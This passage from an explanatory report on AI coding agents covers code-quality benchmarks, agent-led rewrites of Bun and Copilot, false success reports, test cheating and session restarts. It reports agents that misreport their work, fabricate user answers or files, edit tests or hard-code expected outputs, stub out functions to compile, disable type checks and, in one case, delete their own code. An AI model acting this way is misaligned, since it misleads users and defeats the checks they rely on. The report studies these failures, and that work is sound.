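| GPT 5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 14.8% | 9.2% |

Another prompt told the agent to plan before coding. It also lowered erosion, but by less, and all three models fully passed fewer stages with it. The two prompts raised the cost per stage by 12.1% on average.

The instructions mostly improved the starting point, and the code still got worse by about 1.3 percentage points per stage on average. Only GPT 5.4 with the quality prompt produced code that was better at the end than at the start.

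So cleaner code didn't lead to more passes. The instructions may have taken the model's attention away from the requirements, cancelling out a real benefit. Three to eight stages may also be too few for the benefit to show. Erosion may affect a person who has to read the code much sooner than it affects an agent, but the benchmark doesn't test that.

### Comparison with code by people

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks, at up to 30 points in each project's history. Average erosion was 0.34 in the projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns, was 0.19 in the projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. Erosion rose in 53% of the projects and 77% of the agents' runs.

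The agents' erosion also grew five times as fast, at 0.026 per stage against a median of 0.005 between sampled commits. This ratio is hard to interpret because a stage and the gap between two sampled commits are different amounts of work. An agent may add a whole feature in one stage, while two neighbouring samples from an old project may be months apart or differ by a few lines. The comparison also includes only projects that somebody still maintains. It would be fairer to compare the agents with programmers working through the same stages under the same conditions.

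High verbosity isn't always a sign of neglect. Hugging Face's transformers, a major machine-learning library, scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate file for each model family and repeats much of the code across them.

### Newer models on the same benchmark

A leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page includes models released after the paper. (Snorkel AI helped fund the benchmark.) The effort level is a setting for how much the model reasons:

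| Model and effort | Fully passed | Passed the stage's own tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
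| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

Astra's record is only three stages better than GPT 5.5's result. The leaderboard has no scores for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, but nothing in the results so far suggests that a new model will suddenly solve the benchmark. The best score on core tests has risen a little more, from 67.3% in the paper to 74.0% for Opus 5.5.

Verbosity has improved much more than correctness. Astra's code is less verbose than the average human project's but still considerably more eroded. The two rows for Opus 5.5 also suggest that neater code isn't necessarily more correct. With more effort, the model wrote much less eroded code at four times the cost, but fully passed three fewer stages.

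### Two very large rewrites

Despite these scores, agents rewrote at least two programs of several hundred thousand lines in 2026, and both rewrites went into use.

The first is Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside the browser. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust, mainly to get rid of crashes and memory leaks. Sumner, who created Bun, works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5. The job took 11 days in May, with up to 64 agents working at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. It went roughly like this:

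1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, then tried it on three files.
2. Agents translated all 1,448 files. None of the code worked at this point.
3. The agents worked through about 16,000 errors from the Rust compiler, the program that checks the code and turns it into something a computer can run.
4. They got Bun's commands to start and then fixed one failing test after another. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

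Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the first agent's reasoning, and had to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner watched the output and, when something went wrong repeatedly, changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand. At one point, agents were getting code to compile by replacing the difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and within a few hours the agents had stopped doing this.

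Bun's existing test suite was written in TypeScript, so it could run unchanged on the Rust version. On Linux, the suite has more than 60,000 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once all the tests passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

Even so, the rewrite caused 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, a Zig assertion always runs the code inside it, but the Rust version used a kind of assertion that is removed from release builds. One of these assertions contained a step that updated the development server. That step ran in debug builds but not in release builds, which broke live reloading for some projects.

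The other program is the harness behind GitHub's Copilot agent. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) is GitHub's account of how it became 800,000 lines of Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that coding agents wrote most of it in about 14.5 weeks, for roughly $120,000 in tokens. No human read all of the new code. GitHub advertised the migration as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović considers that only narrowly true, because Toub led the work but teammates reviewed it and built the parts that connect it to other software.

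GitHub replaced its program piece by piece, whereas Sumner replaced everything at once. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team merged the work in 128 pull requests (proposed changes that others can review), with automated tests and human review, and kept releasing new versions throughout. The Rust parts could work with the old TypeScript code. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, far more than a reviewer normally reads closely, so the tests must have mattered a great deal.

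### Did the old program make the difference?

A better model doesn't explain why these rewrites succeeded. Fable 5.1 is newer than the model Sumner used, and it fully passed only 13.3% of SlopCodeBench's stages.

The old program and its tests are a much better explanation. If an agent wasn't sure what a function in Bun should do with an odd input, it could read the Zig version. If it got the answer wrong, there was a good chance a test would fail and show it where. SlopCodeBench's agents had only a written description with a few examples, and no test results. This explanation also fits *ExecCritic*, where GPT-5.6 repaired almost half of its failures once it had results from the hidden tests.

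A port also spares the agent most of the decisions that SlopCodeBench tests. Sumner wanted the Rust code to look like a direct translation, so it kept the existing program's organisation. The main exception was a plan to divide Bun into about 100 separately compiled parts. Many of these turned out to have circular dependencies, which Sumner describes as the trickiest kind of compiler error to fix.

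But some of the contrast comes from the scoring. A stage in SlopCodeBench fails if the program fails even one hidden test. Bun's rewrite was clearly a success, but it would have failed too if hidden tests had covered its 19 regressions. Sumner and GitHub also had experienced engineers steering the agents. Nobody has repeated either rewrite without the tests or without the engineers, so we don't know which mattered more.

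One project suggests that agents can build something large without an old program to copy. In a post on "harness engineering", OpenAI describes a codebase that grew from nothing to about a million lines in five months. Three engineers directed Codex and merged about 1,500 pull requests, and their pace increased over time. If every change had become much harder as the code grew, the pace should have dropped. But the number of pull requests doesn't measure how many bugs the agents left behind or how many attempts each fix took. The project also had automated checks from the beginning.

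Agents can also work in a large codebase that they didn't build. Microsoft counted pull requests in dotnet/runtime, a core part of its .NET programming platform and a far larger codebase than any in SlopCodeBench. Of the agent's pull requests that reached a decision, 67.9% were successful, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own staff. The two groups may have had very different tasks, since the agent could open a pull request only when a maintainer asked it to. Those maintainers know the code and can reject a bad change before it becomes part of the project, which the owner of Anna's shop can't do.

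## Why do agents say a bug is fixed when it is not?

Someone who can't read code depends heavily on the agent's closing message. If the agent wrongly reports that a bug is fixed, the owner of Anna's shop may not find out until the next customer complains.

### How often it happens

Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported the state of their own work, usually by claiming success too early, in 22.6% of the episodes in which developers objected to what an agent had done. In one session, a developer asked the agent to check thoroughly that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried to add an IP address, it caused an error because the database lacked a column that the feature needed.

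False reports made up a larger share of episodes on the command line (26.7%) than in code editors (20.4%). But command-line users had fewer episodes overall, so they ran into false reports less often, very roughly once in 75 messages compared with once in 37 in editors.

False reports grew as a share of episodes as the shares of faulty code and wrong diagnoses shrank. Episodes became rarer overall, so agents didn't necessarily misreport more often. Part of the growth may also come from the shift to command-line sessions, since the rise wasn't statistically significant within editor sessions or within command-line sessions.

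The research lab Transluce looked for a similar behaviour, which it calls overselling, in 4,788 sessions from the SWE-chat collection of Baumann and colleagues. Its main figure, in Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), is only 1.8% of sessions, but that covers severe cases alone. With milder cases included, the figure is 34.7%. These are the three numbers side by side:

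| Result | Share of what | What counts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22.6% | Episodes in which a developer objected | The agent misreported the state of its work |
| 34.7% | Sessions | The agent's messages made things look better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than its evidence supported |
| 1.8% | Sessions | Overselling that was blatant or had serious consequences |

Tang and colleagues found about 3,640 episodes with a false report in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions contained one. That is half of Transluce's broader figure, probably mainly because Tang and colleagues counted a false report only if the developer complained. Transluce had a language model, Claude Opus 5, compare the agent's claims with its commands and their output, whether or not the user noticed a problem.

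Transluce also counts claims that may be true but that the agent never checked. In one session, an agent added a link to a website's menu, then requested the page and got only a redirect to the login screen. It still listed the link under "Verified working". Transluce considers this case borderline. In a severe case, an agent's tool for asking the user questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up an answer each time and saved them all as the user's decisions.

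Transluce focused on avoiding false alarms among the severe cases, so the 34.7% is less certain than the 1.8%. Both figures come mostly from one model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was used in 78% of the sessions. In sessions by Transluce's own staff, overselling was much rarer: 5.7% overall and 0.1% severe. The tasks and users were different, so the comparison doesn't show why the rates were lower.

### When the agent doesn't know that the fix failed

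The simplest explanation is that the agent never tested what was failing. The agent with the menu link, for example, couldn't see the menu. Agents on benchmarks often fail to reproduce a bug because they can't get the project to run, which also stops them from checking a fix. Nobody knows how many false reports begin this way. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of 48% of the false reports they studied, and their logs often leave out what the agent ran.

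In other cases the agent does run a test, but the test checks the wrong thing. Tang and colleagues describe an agent that had to add tests for a function that interprets years, and wrote one that expected 1961 where the function returned 1936. The test failed, which exposed the agent's misunderstanding. If the agent had also written the function, it could have made the same mistake in both, and the test would have passed.

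A correct test can also be too narrow. On Monday, the agent in Anna's shop checked only that two spellings of an address matched, which they did. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests for this problem with 30 tasks, from small data-reading programs to operating system kernels. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, but not the tests that combine features as a real user would. According to The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026), every leading model did about as well as possible on the visible tests but consistently failed hidden ones. Some failures came from subtle bugs, but in one extreme case the program contained a 2,900-line table of memorised test cases.

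Even tests written by a project's own maintainers can miss many problems. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, real issues from software projects. Its changes passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the issues, but when METR's reviewers read a sample of the changes, they found none that a project could accept without further work. A change can fix a bug and still not meet that standard, so the result doesn't show that the bugs remained.

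A wrong diagnosis can also lead to a false report, because the agent chooses its test based on the diagnosis. If an agent believes that outdated settings are stopping a website from building, it may change the settings, confirm that the new ones are in place and report success. Tang and colleagues found that agents often settle on a diagnosis too early, but they don't show how many false reports result from this.

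The data show that false reports and faulty code occur in the same session 1.2 times as often as they would if they were unrelated. For example, if each occurred in 20% of sessions, both would occur in 4% of sessions by chance, but in 4.8% at this ratio. The link is weak, perhaps because many false reports aren't about faulty code. In 27.6% of false reports, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for instance by reporting that it had met a condition when it hadn't.

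### Why the agent doesn't say that it isn't sure

None of this explains why an agent says a bug is fixed when it hasn't tested the fix, since it could instead write, "I changed the login page but couldn't test it." Transluce counts a claim as overselling only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report like this one.

Sometimes an agent says a bug is fixed even though it has seen the failure. Transluce's list of ways agents oversell their work includes summaries that leave out errors from the agent's own output. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tests for similar behaviour with five types of task. In one of its examples, an agent reports a successful download and hands over a file it made up.

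Tang and colleagues suggest that training is partly responsible. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tests can score code automatically, but the accuracy of a report is harder to score. If the score depends only on test results, admitting that something was left unchecked doesn't raise it. If the score also depends on the report but the grader can't verify it, a confident report may score better than an accurate one.

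In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt reports that Claude Opus 4.5 regularly left out parts of large tasks and then claimed to have finished. It tended to skip the difficult parts, where a failure would have been obvious, and its reports often contained long lists of completed work with tick marks. Greenblatt guesses that training had rewarded the model for skipping such parts without mentioning it. Opus 4.6 was better but still had the problem.

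These are one researcher's impressions. Greenblatt says his tasks are unusually hard and the agents often work unsupervised for long periods. He expects the problem to be much less common in ordinary programming when the user follows the work closely. Vibe coding may fall somewhere in between, since the programming is usually ordinary but nobody reads the code.

Greenblatt also found that when he asked, "did you complete the full instructions?", the model usually admitted immediately that it hadn't. So the model had the information it needed to report accurately. It may have been hiding this earlier, or the question may have prompted it to compare its work with the instructions for the first time, but asking takes little effort in either case.

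Some evidence also suggests that models take grading into account. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on how it tested the model and what risks it found, has a section on "verbalized metagaming", OpenAI's term for a model reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded. This fits the training explanation but doesn't confirm it. A direct test would train two copies of a model, reward only one for accurate reports, and compare what they write about failed fixes.

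### What models do after repeated failure

An agent that can't fix a bug may still find a way to make the tests pass. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often this happens. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. If the correct answer to a problem is 2, the altered test might require 3. They told the models to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could therefore pass only by cheating.

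When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the repository tasks from SWE-bench, but on only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems. Claude models mostly edited the tests, even though they were told not to. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a test and returned the expected answer. A user who sees only that the tests pass can't tell this cheating from a real fix.

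Zhong and colleagues also tested what affects the cheating rate, using tasks where two tests contradict each other:

- **More attempts.** The models could submit up to ten solutions and see which tests had failed. Allowing repeated submissions raised the average cheating rate on repository tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.
- **Stricter instructions.** On the short problems, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time with a loose prompt and 1% with the strictest one. On repository tasks, the stricter prompt lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%.
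- **A way out.** When the models could end a repository task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. The rise from 33% to 38% is weak evidence for this, because a model whose tendency to cheat stayed constant would also cheat more often if it had more chances. Giving models an accepted way to stop without a passing result had a much larger effect, which suggests that OpenAI's models often cheated because they lacked one.

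The benchmark measures cheating in the code rather than false reports, and a model could cheat and then admit it. Unlike the benchmark's impossible tests, real bugs usually have an honest solution, but an agent that can't find it is in much the same position as if there were none.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) provides more direct evidence that failure itself matters. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back into the model and identified a pattern of internal activity for each emotion. They then gave the model programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. In one, it had to add up lists of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt and grew stronger after each failure. It peaked when the model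 considered a shortcut that worked only because all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and it subsided once the shortcut passed the tests.

The model cheated more when the researchers artificially strengthened the "desperate" pattern, and less when they strengthened the "calm" one. So the "desperate" pattern can cause cheating, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the cheating in ordinary sessions it accounts for. Anthropic says the results don't establish whether the model feels anything. Tone is a poor warning sign, because with the "desperate" pattern strengthened, the model sometimes cheated while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

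Newer models cheat less on tests like these, but they haven't stopped. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports cheating rates on impossible coding problems. It also lists cases in which the model made up input data or retried a failed action hundreds of times.

| Model | No instruction against cheating | With an instruction against cheating |
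| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |

Honesty hasn't improved steadily either. Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The pressure came from instructions to state something false, so the finding may not apply to an agent stuck on a bug. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that a lack of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

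Google's Gemini reacted very differently to failure in the summer of 2025. PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's 'cautiously optimistic'* describes how Gemini behaved when a user left it working on a compiler in Cursor. After a large rewrite, Gemini wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic" that the next test would pass. Two attempts later, it called itself "an absolute fool". It made more than 20 further attempts, with increasingly desperate comments, and ended by writing "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* describes another case, from June 2025, in which Gemini wrote that nobody could trust it any more and then deleted the code files it had created.

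Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, blamed Gemini's endless repetition on an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. That doesn't explain why Gemini couldn't fix the compiler. The user could at least see that something was wrong, which a confident false report would have hidden.

### How a false report prolongs the loop

A false report ends the search for the bug too early and gives the next search a wrong starting point. Suppose the agent in Anna's shop can't reach the payment company, so it tests its repair against a fake reply that it wrote itself. The test passes, the agent reports that payments work, and Anna moves on. Two days later, a customer asks why she never got a receipt. Anna opens a new session and writes that payments are fine but receipts aren't going out. The shop sends a receipt only after a payment, and no payment has gone through.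 But because Anna wrote that payments were fine, the agent changes the email code several times, without success, instead of checking the page with the bug.

Cheating on a test can do the same kind of damage, because the test will no longer reveal the bug in later sessions. Transluce found that agents had weakened some check on their own work in 14.7% of SWE-chat sessions. One such check is type checking, which catches certain errors before the program runs. In one session, the agent turned it off for the files in two folders instead of fixing the errors.

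Agents can also mislead each other. Greenblatt often saw agents get something important wrong, apparently because they had relied on another agent's misleading account. Even agents assigned to review the work critically believed some of these accounts. None of these studies measured how many extra fix attempts a false report causes, but Tang and colleagues found that false reports recur in neighbouring sessions more often than expected by chance.

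A fresh start removes the false claim only from the conversation. If the claim is also in a commit message, a code comment or a progress file, the next agent may read it there and treat it as fact.

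## When should a session be restarted, and what should be carried over?

When a session stalls, its conversation and changed files can each hinder the next fix attempt. The agent may keep building on a wrong guess in the conversation, and failed patches may remain in the files. Tools for getting unstuck differ mainly in whether they change the conversation, the files, or both.

| Tool | What stays | What goes | Stall it may cure |
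| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearing the conversation | All files, including failed edits | Everything said and found in the session | The agent keeps building on an early wrong guess |
| Returning to a checkpoint | Code, conversation or both, as they were at an earlier message | Whatever came after that message | Failed fixes have piled up in the code |
| Compaction | The files and a summary | Details missing from the summary | The conversation is running out of room |
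| Subagent (a separate agent with its own context) | The main conversation, plus the subagent's report | The subagent's own reading and dead ends | The diagnosis needs a lot of reading, or a fresh look |
| Switching to another model | The files, and the conversation if the harness passes it on | The first model's habits | The first model has a blind spot |

None of these would have solved the problem at Anna's shop on Wednesday, because the agent there had too little history. It needed a note about Monday and Tuesday.

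Claude Code creates a checkpoint at every prompt, and the user can restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring only the code undoes the failed edits but keeps the record of them in the conversation. However, according to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, checkpoints cover only changes made with Claude's file-editing tools, not those made by commands. *Returning to Development States* (2026) lists installed packages, database contents and running services as things that any record of source files misses. If a failed fix has altered a customer database, for example, restoring the code doesn't undo the damage. The paper's solution is a snapshot of the whole machine.

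A subagent receives a task, works on it in its own context and returns a summary. It hasn't seen the main agent's reasoning, so it may catch a mistaken assumption that the main agent no longer checks. Sumner's reviewers in the Bun rewrite worked this way. Anthropic warns that a reviewer asked to find problems will usually report some even when the work is sound.

Vaughan recommends giving the bug to a model from another company, but gives no data to support this. The advice is plausible, since agents that share a model tend to fail on the same tasks.

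### What a summary loses

When Codex compacts a conversation, the model writes the summary that replaces it, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026). Codex then warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compressing a session's history lowers an agent's success rate, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs. The researchers stopped one successful run of each task partway through, had a model summarise the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary. The agent finished an average of only 56.7% of the tasks across 12 summarising models.

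The 96 coding tasks went better, at about 74% on average and 81.2% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. One reason is that the files hold much of the progress. These are the percentages of coding tasks finished with and without a summary:

| Point of interruption | Files only | Files and summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter of the way | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Halfway | 58.1 | 72.7 |
| Three quarters | 71.9 | 86.1 |

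The losses may be overstated, because the agent got only as many further steps as the successful run had needed. The coding runs were also short, averaging 8,800 tokens, so the summaries were tiny. In practice, compaction usually happens much later in a conversation.

How the runs failed matters more for debugging. The agent often repeated work until it ran out of steps when a summary left something out, and tended to stop too early when a summary presented a tentative finding as settled. Compaction can therefore preserve a guess that the user wants to discard. In a debugging loop, a summary could turn "the hosting settings may be the cause" into "the cause is the hosting settings", and the next fix attempt would start from that assumption.

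A harness can reduce the loss by keeping the full record outside the context, where the agent can look things up. *You don't need long context* (2026) proposes this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service built that way. It also helps to tell the agent that its history is incomplete. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), the harness Pi opens every compacted context with a sentence explaining that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation.

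### Should you start again after two or three failures?

Anthropic's guide recommends clearing the conversation after two failed corrections and writing a better prompt that includes what the user has learned. Vaughan sets the limit at three. *Vibe Coding Failure Patterns and Solutions* (Kim and Yegge, 2025) recommends limiting debugging attempts and opening a new session with a simplified problem.

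All of this is advice, and the evidence for it is limited. Anthropic claims that a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections, but gives no data. Vaughan relies on the GPT-4 curve from the Debugging Decay Index, but that curve can fall simply because the hard bugs are left over. The index's fresh-start experiment supports restarting, but mainly for small models writing single functions.

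When agents work on whole repositories, restarting early with nothing carried over seems to be a bad idea. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 147,002 recorded runs, many of them repeated attempts at the same issue. It simulated stopping a run after 20,000 tokens and replacing it with another recorded attempt, with both attempts sharing one token budget. Letting the first run continue solved more issues at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 set-ups compared. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, for example, OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder solved 46.2% of issues without restarts and 41.5% with them. The researchers also trained several monitors to predict, from the first 20,000 tokens, which of two attempts at the same issue would succeed, but the monitors did no better than chance.

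These restarts differ somewhat from the ones the rule recommends. In the largest set of runs, only about a third had edited any code by 20,000 tokens, so most of the abandoned runs hadn't yet tried a fix. A user who has seen two fixes fail has better reason to abandon a session.

There is often a good moment to restart, but it's hard to find. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) took 47 failed runs of Qwen3.6-27B, resumed each one many times from different points, and counted how often it succeeded. The largest drop in the chance of success typically came about 28% of the way through. In 35 of the 47 runs, the drop came at or before the agent's first edit. In the runs they read closely, it usually came where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis.

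For 30 of these runs, the measurements identified a point where restarting should improve the chance of success. Real restarts with the remaining budget succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. But finding such points took about 331 extra runs per failure. Two rules that took less computation lowered expected success. Restarting every run at step 10 lowered it by 7 percentage points, and restarting where an AI judge identified the first mistake lowered it by 3 to 8. This was partly because both rules interrupted runs that would have succeeded.

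If interactive sessions go wrong in the same way, the agent settles on the wrong diagnosis well before the second fix fails, so going back one message would not be enough. The user would have to return to a point before that diagnosis or start a new session.

The success of a restart also depends on what the new session receives. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used a small monitor to stop runs that seemed likely to fail, and tested two kinds of restart on 100 issues, five times each. Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% without restarts and 66.8% when restarted from nothing. It solved 71.8% when the new run could inspect the old run's edits, then apply or discard them. These edits were not applied at first and were labelled as unverified.

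The difference came partly from false alarms, meaning stopped runs that would have succeeded if left alone. Of these, 27.5% failed when restarted from nothing, compared with 8.8% when restarted with the old edits. Restarting with the old edits used 43.8% more tokens than running without restarts. Some of the gain may also come from letting the old run finish its current edits before it stopped.

Two failed fixes are therefore a reasonable signal to stop and reconsider, though there is no particular evidence for that number. Clearing the conversation is most likely to help if the next session gets new information, such as an exact description of when the fault occurs. Given the same prompt and code, the same model may well make the same mistake, as it did five times on the schemars issue. If failed patches are part of the trouble, the user also has to undo them. Anthropic's rule combines a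 clean conversation with a better prompt, and no experiment described here separates their effects.

### What a handover note should contain

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, tested how much a new agent gains from its predecessor's records. They interrupted Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points across 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and had another agent continue from the same files. When that agent was also Qwen3.6-27B, the results were:

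| What the new agent received | Tasks solved | Median actions and outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 |
| Files and the full log | 52.5% | 41 |
| Files and a free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 |
| Files and structured notes | 50.8% | 55 |

Notes saved almost half the work, but the rise in solved tasks was small enough that it could be due to chance. The rise was larger when a different model, Devstral, took over. It solved 34.3% of tasks with files only and about 44% with either kind of note.

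The cases most like a debugging loop were the 31 in which the first agent had seen a test fail and then edited the code again. In these, the best kind of handover solved 4 more cases than files alone for Qwen and 6 more for Devstral. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few cases. The first agent was also interrupted at fixed events, not because it was stuck, and in 61 of the 181 cases the code was already correct. Notes from a stalled session may therefore be less reliable.

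The structured notes had set fields, including the changed files, the latest test command, what remained uncertain and how to verify the result. The prompt presented the notes as historical evidence that the new agent should check. That precaution seems important, because Wang and colleagues noticed that long written summaries made the new agent stick to the old reasoning. They give no figures for this, but it led them to avoid written summaries altogether.

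A note is safer if it separates what someone observed from what someone concluded. For Anna's shop, it could read:

- **Symptom:** Anna signed up as Anna@Example.com and can't log in as anna@example.com. The error is "no such user".
- **How to reproduce it:** Create an account with capitals in the address, then log in without them.
- **Tried on Monday:** Made `clean_email` convert addresses to lower case. Login worked, but looking up her saved card failed with "customer not found".
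- **Tried on Tuesday:** Removed the conversion. The card lookup worked, but login failed again.
- **Known:** The payment company treats the two spellings as different customers.
- **Guess, not tested:** The login page could ignore capitals without any change to `clean_email`.
- **Before finishing:** Test both login and the card lookup.

The entries for Monday and Tuesday are the most valuable because the information in them isn't in the code. They also record what happened after each change, which is more useful than a note like "lower case doesn't work".

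The stalled agent can draft such a note, but the draft may repeat the false claim that caused the stall, so the user should ask for the actual error messages and test output. Kim and Yegge also advise dating progress documents and deleting plans once the work is done, because agents may otherwise work from outdated ones.

### Harnesses that restart on purpose

Some harnesses use restarts and notes as their normal way of working. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), published on 26 November, compares the problem to a project staffed by engineers in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the last shift. ZenML's summary describes the solution:

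1. In the first session, an initialiser agent writes a list of features, sets up git and creates a progress file.
2. In each later session, a coding agent makes a limited amount of progress and leaves the code in a clean state for the next one.
3. The agent tests the application in a browser, as a user would.

This was meant to prevent half-finished features, repeated work and agents declaring the project complete too soon.

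In a later post, Anthropic explains that the restarts also addressed a problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rushed to finish when it seemed to be near its context limit. Compaction didn't fix this, but starting a new session with a handover file did. The problem was largely gone in Claude Opus 4.5, so Anthropic dropped the restarts and let one session run with automatic compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the restarts "dead weight" on that model. A rule about restarting can therefore become outdated when a new model is released.

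The later harness instead kept separate agents for planning the application, building it, and clicking through the running program to report faults. When asked for a game maker, Opus 4.5 working alone produced one whose games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced one whose games were playable, but it cost more than 20 times as much. This single comparison doesn't show how much each part of the harness contributed.

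A "Ralph" loop, named after the *Simpsons* character Ralph Wiggum, is a much simpler version. A script repeatedly starts the agent with the same prompt in a fresh context. Each time, the agent reads the task list and progress file, does some work, records it and stops. In *Long-running Agents*, Osmani writes that you can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a data file. He recommends the pattern from practice and doesn't report how often it succeeds.

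Ralph loops suit a long list of separate tasks better than a single difficult bug. If the bug is hard for the model, the script repeats the same failure, and the user pays for each attempt.

### Loop detectors and limits

A harness can also detect loops itself. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a detector that computes a short code from each tool call's name and arguments and compares it with the codes from the last 20 calls. If the same call keeps recurring, usually by the third time, the harness pauses and asks the user whether to allow it. This catches an agent that keeps opening a file that doesn't exist, but not one that writes a different wrong fix each time.

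Nanda and colleagues built a system at Meta that uses a language model as the observer. The model reads the agent's trajectory at regular intervals, and if it finds a loop, a failing tool call or a departure from the instructions, it inserts advice that only the agent sees. In a 15-day trial on half of the users' traffic, the system reduced tokens per session by 5.3% and interventions by engineers by 4.2%. These effects are real but modest, and they combine the results of addressing all three problems.

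Agents "recovered" in about 91% of the cases with a single intervention, meaning that the unwanted behaviour stopped and the agent made progress over the next 15 steps, whether or not it fixed the bug. The rate was 74% for reasoning problems (mainly loops) that needed repeated interventions. In a sample of the failures, the most common reason was that the agent ignored the advice.

Advice can also do harm. Wang and colleagues tested a system in which Claude Sonnet 4 corrected another agent as it worked. With these corrections, the share of issues solved rose by 4.2 percentage points for the weaker Qwen3.5-9B but fell by 3.2 points for the stronger Qwen3.6-27B.

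If advice doesn't work, a limit at least caps the time and tokens an agent uses. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) scanned 6,549 agent projects and found 68 loops with no effective limit. One program kept asking a model for a plan until it got one it could read, with no cap on retries, time or tokens. Claude Code lets users add a script that stops the agent from finishing until a check passes, but lets the agent finish once the script has blocked it eight times in a row. Gibbs (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, recommends limiting corrections and enforcing stopping rules, but says he has no measured savings to report.

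*Failure as a Process* (2026) found that agents' successful attempts to recover from serious errors were much shorter than their failed attempts, and recommends capping the effort spent on recovery. The same pattern would appear if harder errors took longer and failed more often, so it doesn't show where to set the cap. A stronger reason to stop is that in 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence.

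An agent with a limit should therefore also be allowed to give up. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated far less when it could end a task by asking for human help. Kim and Yegge advise taking over the debugging by hand at this point. A user who can't program has to find someone who can, and the handover note will save that person time too.

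## Do instruction files and other context tools help?

A handover note passes on what one session learned about a bug. Other tools supply more general knowledge, and they do so whether or not anything has gone wrong:

| Tool | Knowledge it supplies | Possible use in Anna's shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
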